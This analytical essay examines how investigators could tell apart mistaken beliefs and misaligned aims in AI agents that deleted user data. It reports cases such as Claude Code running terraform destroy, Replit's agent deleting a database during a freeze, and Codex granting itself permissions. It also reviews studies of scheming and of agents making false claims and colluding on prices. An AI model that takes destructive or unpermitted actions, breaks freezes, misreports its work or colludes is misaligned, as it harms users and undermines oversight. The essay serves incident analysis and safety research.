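*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes more deletions in a collection of incidents posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, Anthropic's Claude Code ran "terraform destroy", a command that removes the cloud infrastructure a project manages through the tool Terraform, and deleted a production system with two and a half years of students' submissions. The paper doesn't report the user's instruction or what the agent had observed, so any of Ezell and colleagues' four kinds of error could explain the deletion.

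In another case, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the D: drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute this to a misinterpreted instruction, but a badly written command could have had the same effect. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that its agent moved a project successfully and then decided to delete the empty original folder. Because of nested quotation marks, Windows received a command to delete the C: drive, and about 200 GB was lost.

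A commenter in another forum thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, says this scenario is familiar. Cursor's agent may have correctly identified the folder it was trying to delete, which would make the loss an action execution error. An investigator would need to compare the command the model wrote with the one Windows received to determine whether the same thing happened with Antigravity.

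### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues treat the agent's error as the last step in a causal chain. The earlier causes are system factors and contextual factors. *System factors* stay the same across uses: the training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). *Contextual factors* depend on the job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information was available.

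| | Gemini CLI | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| system factors | no automatic check that a command had worked | an agent able to change the live database during a freeze |
| contextual factors | a task that involved renaming the folder in use; a move command that could overwrite files | poorly separated test and live data |
| cognitive errors | observation or understanding | unknown |

Each factor suggests a different repair, and some repairs work regardless of what the agent believed. A freeze that locked the database would have stopped the Replit agent under all three explanations. Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent broke another freeze within seconds on 20 July. Users can also limit an agent themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code can ask for permission before certain actions, but that some programmers let it decide more on its own to save time.

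To choose between the remaining explanations, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. The next table compares the most relevant of these records with what the press accounts of the two incidents contain.

| Record | What it could settle | Gemini CLI | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything the model received, including tool output | whether it overlooked a fact or never had it | perhaps in the linked transcript | a few quoted instructions |
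| reasoning written before the action | what it took to be true | not reported | not reported |
| actions with times | the order of events | partly reported | only from Lemkin's posts |
| scaffolding code and logs | whether an error message reached the model | code public, logs not reported | not reported |
| exact model version and settings | whether a rerun is a fair test | not reported | not reported |
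| state of the files or database before and after | what the action changed | described by Gupta | recovered by rollback, not published |

Much of the Replit record consists of screenshots that Lemkin chose to post. As with Cruise's videos, that choice affects which faults an outsider can find.

Ezell and colleagues' table links tool output only to contextual factors. That seems too narrow, because both cases show that identifying an observation error requires knowing what information the agent received. Elsewhere, though, they give an example that fits this point, in which a coding agent fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding doesn't pass on all the error messages.

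Public incident databases rarely contain such records, because they depend on news stories and voluntary reports. Developers have the logs but may not keep them for long. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic, which keeps logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers choose to have nothing stored. They recommend that incident reports include redacted logs and the exact model version, and that developers keep the complete logs for investigators.

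### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Gemini CLI wrote that it had failed Gupta "completely and catastrophically" and that reviewing its commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". Replit's agent admitted to a catastrophic error of judgement and wrote that it had "panicked".

A language model writes its account of a failure afterwards, using the text in its input at that time. It can quote the log accurately, but it has no stored record of the computation that produced the earlier command. Replit's agent quoted the freeze instruction, which shows that it had access to the instruction when it wrote the account, but not that it had taken the instruction into account before running the command. Nothing in the published record supports the agent's claim that it panicked.

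The wording of a question also shapes the agent's answer. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. Because the question already included those details, the agent could produce a full confession by agreeing. Ezell and colleagues note that user feedback can train models to give agreeable answers instead of correct ones, which makes an apology likely whatever caused the deletion.

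Agents can also give similar apologies for a failed check, a broken instruction or a faulty command. According to the forum post *CRITICAL BUG*, Antigravity wiped a user's C: drive, then blamed a "code error" and took full responsibility for an "unprecedented disaster".

Investigators can still test the parts of a confession that concern the outside world. The claim that Replit had no working rollback was false, which is a good reason to distrust the untestable claims in the same conversation.

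### Mistaken, or pursuing something else

An agent with the right aim may delete data because it has the wrong facts. An agent that has the facts right and deletes the data may be choosing badly for its user's aim, or choosing well for a different one.

A small model shows why. Let q be the agent's estimate of the probability that a command will destroy live data. Let w be the weight it gives to avoiding that loss, and set the benefit of continuing the task at 1. The agent runs the command if q × w is less than 1. The figures below are invented.

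| Agent | q | w | q × w | If told truthfully that the command will erase live data (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful but mistaken | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | q × w = 50, so it stops |
| informed but indifferent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | q × w = 0.5, so it runs the command |

Both agents delete the database, and the log of their actions is identical. Mehta and colleagues' lava game had the same problem.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), that an observer who allows for unlimited irrationality can attribute any aim to an agent, whatever it does. They describe behaviour as a policy π, which gives the agent's action in every situation. A reward function R describes what the agent wants, and a planner p turns R into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes everything between wanting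 and acting, such as false beliefs, biases and poor reasoning. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some absurd explanations are very simple:

- The agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it did.
- It wants nothing and would have acted this way whatever its aims.
- It is perfectly irrational and always does the opposite of what would serve its aims.

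Each of these explanations can be built from the agent's policy with a few extra lines of code. Any sensible explanation must also contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than these. Simplicity alone is therefore no reason to prefer "the agent wanted to tidy the files and was wrong about the folder" to "the agent wanted to overwrite them".

The theorem applies even to an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so more reruns can't show whether a false belief or a wrong aim caused the failure without further assumptions. People often make such assumptions about each other. If someone turns back after being told a bridge is out, we assume they did not want to drive into the river. With coding agents, the useful assumption is that a true statement in the input changes what the agent believes but not its aims. This is reasonable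 for "this folder does not exist", but less so for a warning in capital letters, which may also make the agent more cautious.

### Defaulting to error

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to make this judgement thousands of times. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and they searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts that might show it. A language model, told to keep doubtful posts, screened about 3.4 million and passed 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9, but was told to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. To be included, a post needed a score of at least 5, which required scheming-related behaviour to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents, 516 of them with the minimum score.

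The rule guards against mistaking bugs for scheming, but it also discards some real cases. If 100 posts each have a 30 percent chance of showing scheming, the rule rejects them all, and about 30 of the rejections are wrong. It is also likely to miss agents that hide their aims well, because their actions look like ordinary mistakes.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the purpose. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed case does harm M, flagging a post is worthwhile when the probability of scheming is above F/(F + M). A threshold of one half corresponds to equal harms. If missing a case is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 10 percent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues want their method to support both research and emergency response, but an emergency team would probably need the lower threshold.

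They write that the true rate of scheming-related behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, mainly because many users never report what they see, and that only developers' internal data could show how much higher. Their validation can't establish the true rate because it measured agreement about how a post reads, not whether the agent was scheming. On 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.77 and 0.70).

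The rule also didn't exclude every mistake. Their examples of "strategic deception" include a coding agent that told its user it had saved files to disk when it had kept them only in its working text. The user asked it twice to verify this, and the data were later lost. An agent that mistook a failed or imagined save for a real one, much as Gemini CLI did with its folder, would have said the same thing.

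Shaffer Shane and colleagues also count "scheming-related" behaviour, such as a single action against the user's intentions, even if the agent hid nothing. An unwanted deletion can fit that description whether or not the agent had the facts right. They acknowledge that limited capabilities could explain the database deletions better than hidden aims. The 698 incidents are therefore not a count of agents with aims of their own. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319 in five months, but wider use, better reporting or a change in the models could have caused the rise.

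### False claims in a simulated market

In a simulation, researchers can compare what an agent says with a complete record of what happened. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,583 emails between language models running competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Its method classed 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, which covers false factual claims, manipulation, collusion and threats. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails made false claims, such as that a payment had gone through.

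Li and colleagues separate three ways in which a false claim can arise.

| Source of the false claim | What they found |
|---|---|
| no tool could settle it | the tools kept no history of product transfers, and other records could settle only 4 of 70 false claims about them |
| a tool could settle it, but the agent did not check | in 79.5 percent of emails with a checkable claim, the agent checked none of these claims just before sending |
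| the agent checked and made the false claim anyway | 73 percent of 137 false claims about payments followed a look at the ledger within the previous simulated day |

The third row looks most like lying, but it would also include an agent that misread or forgot the ledger. Claims that followed a relevant check were false 44.1 percent of the time, compared with 29.1 percent for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for claim type and model. Agents may also check more often when a situation is confusing, which could explain some of the difference.

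Some of the checks, like Gemini CLI's look at the empty source folder, could not confirm what the agent claimed. Agents had checked their inventory just before making 51.4 percent of their false claims about product transfers, compared with 15.9 percent of their true ones. An inventory shows what is in stock now, not whether a particular delivery took place.

Li and colleagues also searched the agents' reasoning for signs of intent. The reasoning explicitly confirmed a misaligned intention in 33 (15.1 percent) of the 218 flagged emails for which it was available. Most of the 33 involved collusion, where the plan itself reveals the intent. One agent, for example, reasoned that it should contact a competitor about pricing and then proposed common prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The 15.1 percent is therefore not the share of false claims that were lies. Among the 131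 false factual claims, the main judge found no confirmed intent, while two other judge models found 4 cases in 127 and 5 in 105.

These figures are lower limits, because the judges read only summaries of the reasoning. The main judge also found 69 emails that looked innocent although the reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation. Li and colleagues conclude that they can neither establish nor rule out intent. They do rule out a general inability to follow through, since agents kept 56.9 percent of the transfer promises they made in misaligned emails and 31.5 percent of those in neutral ones.

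### Whether "belief" is the right word

A sceptic could reject the choice between a false belief and a wrong aim. Language models continue text, and in their training data a command to create a folder is often followed by a command to move files into it. Gemini CLI may have continued that sequence without representing whether the folder existed. Saying that it "believed" in the folder would then only restate that it moved the files. The model might also give different answers about the folder depending on how someone asked, so there would be no single estimate to call true or false.

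The same doubt applies to aims. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report criticism that scheming experiments rely on anecdotes and may prompt models to role-play an evil AI. An agent that confesses to panic when an angry user confronts it could also be playing a role. Ezell and colleagues avoid this problem because they use their categories only to suggest hypotheses.

But the sceptic's explanation and the false-belief explanation lead to different predictions. If the agent relied on a false estimate of the folder, a clear statement that the folder doesn't exist should stop it from moving the files. If it was following a habitual sequence, it may move them anyway. Engineers can usefully talk about an agent's beliefs if doing so predicts such differences, whatever the model's inner life is like. The repairs also differ, because an agent that ignores correct information needs a check enforced by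 the scaffolding rather than more information.

### Evidence that could separate them

A complete log of what the model received is the easiest evidence to obtain. If no error message reached Gemini CLI, it can't have ignored one. Reasoning written before an action is also more useful than an admission of fault written afterwards. In one of Shaffer Shane and colleagues' cases, OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it had read-only access, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file. It therefore probably hadn't missed the restriction, though written reasoning isn't conclusive, and Codex may have misjudged whether the restriction applied to the task.

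Investigators can test the remaining explanations by rerunning the agent with corrected facts. In the Replit case, they could restore the database in an isolated copy of the system and run the agent many times from just before the deletion, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the input | If the deletions stop, the likely fault was |
|---|---|
| state that the database is live and the command will erase it | a false estimate of the command's effect |
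| repeat the freeze instruction just before the command | an overlooked or lost instruction |
| add an irrelevant sentence of similar length | none of these, since any interruption may be enough |

If the agent deletes the data even when given both facts, a false estimate is a poor explanation. The agent could instead be following a habit, reasoning badly or giving the user's instruction too little weight. Investigators need the same model version, settings and scaffolding as in the incident to run this test fairly, and Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access for serious incidents.

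With such access, investigators could also examine the model's internal activity. They could run the agent through thousands of file operations, half of which fail, and train a probe to detect whether the model represents the folder as existing. They could then apply the probe to the model's activity just before the first file moved. The probe might only pick up the wording of the terminal's output, so they would also need to alter the representation and see whether the agent's next command changed.

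A probe for aims is harder to build. Researchers can choose whether a folder exists, so they know the correct label for every training example. They have no comparable way to know what an agent is really pursuing. They could instruct some agents to destroy data and others to protect it, but a probe trained on those examples might detect the instruction and miss an aim that nobody had given the agent.
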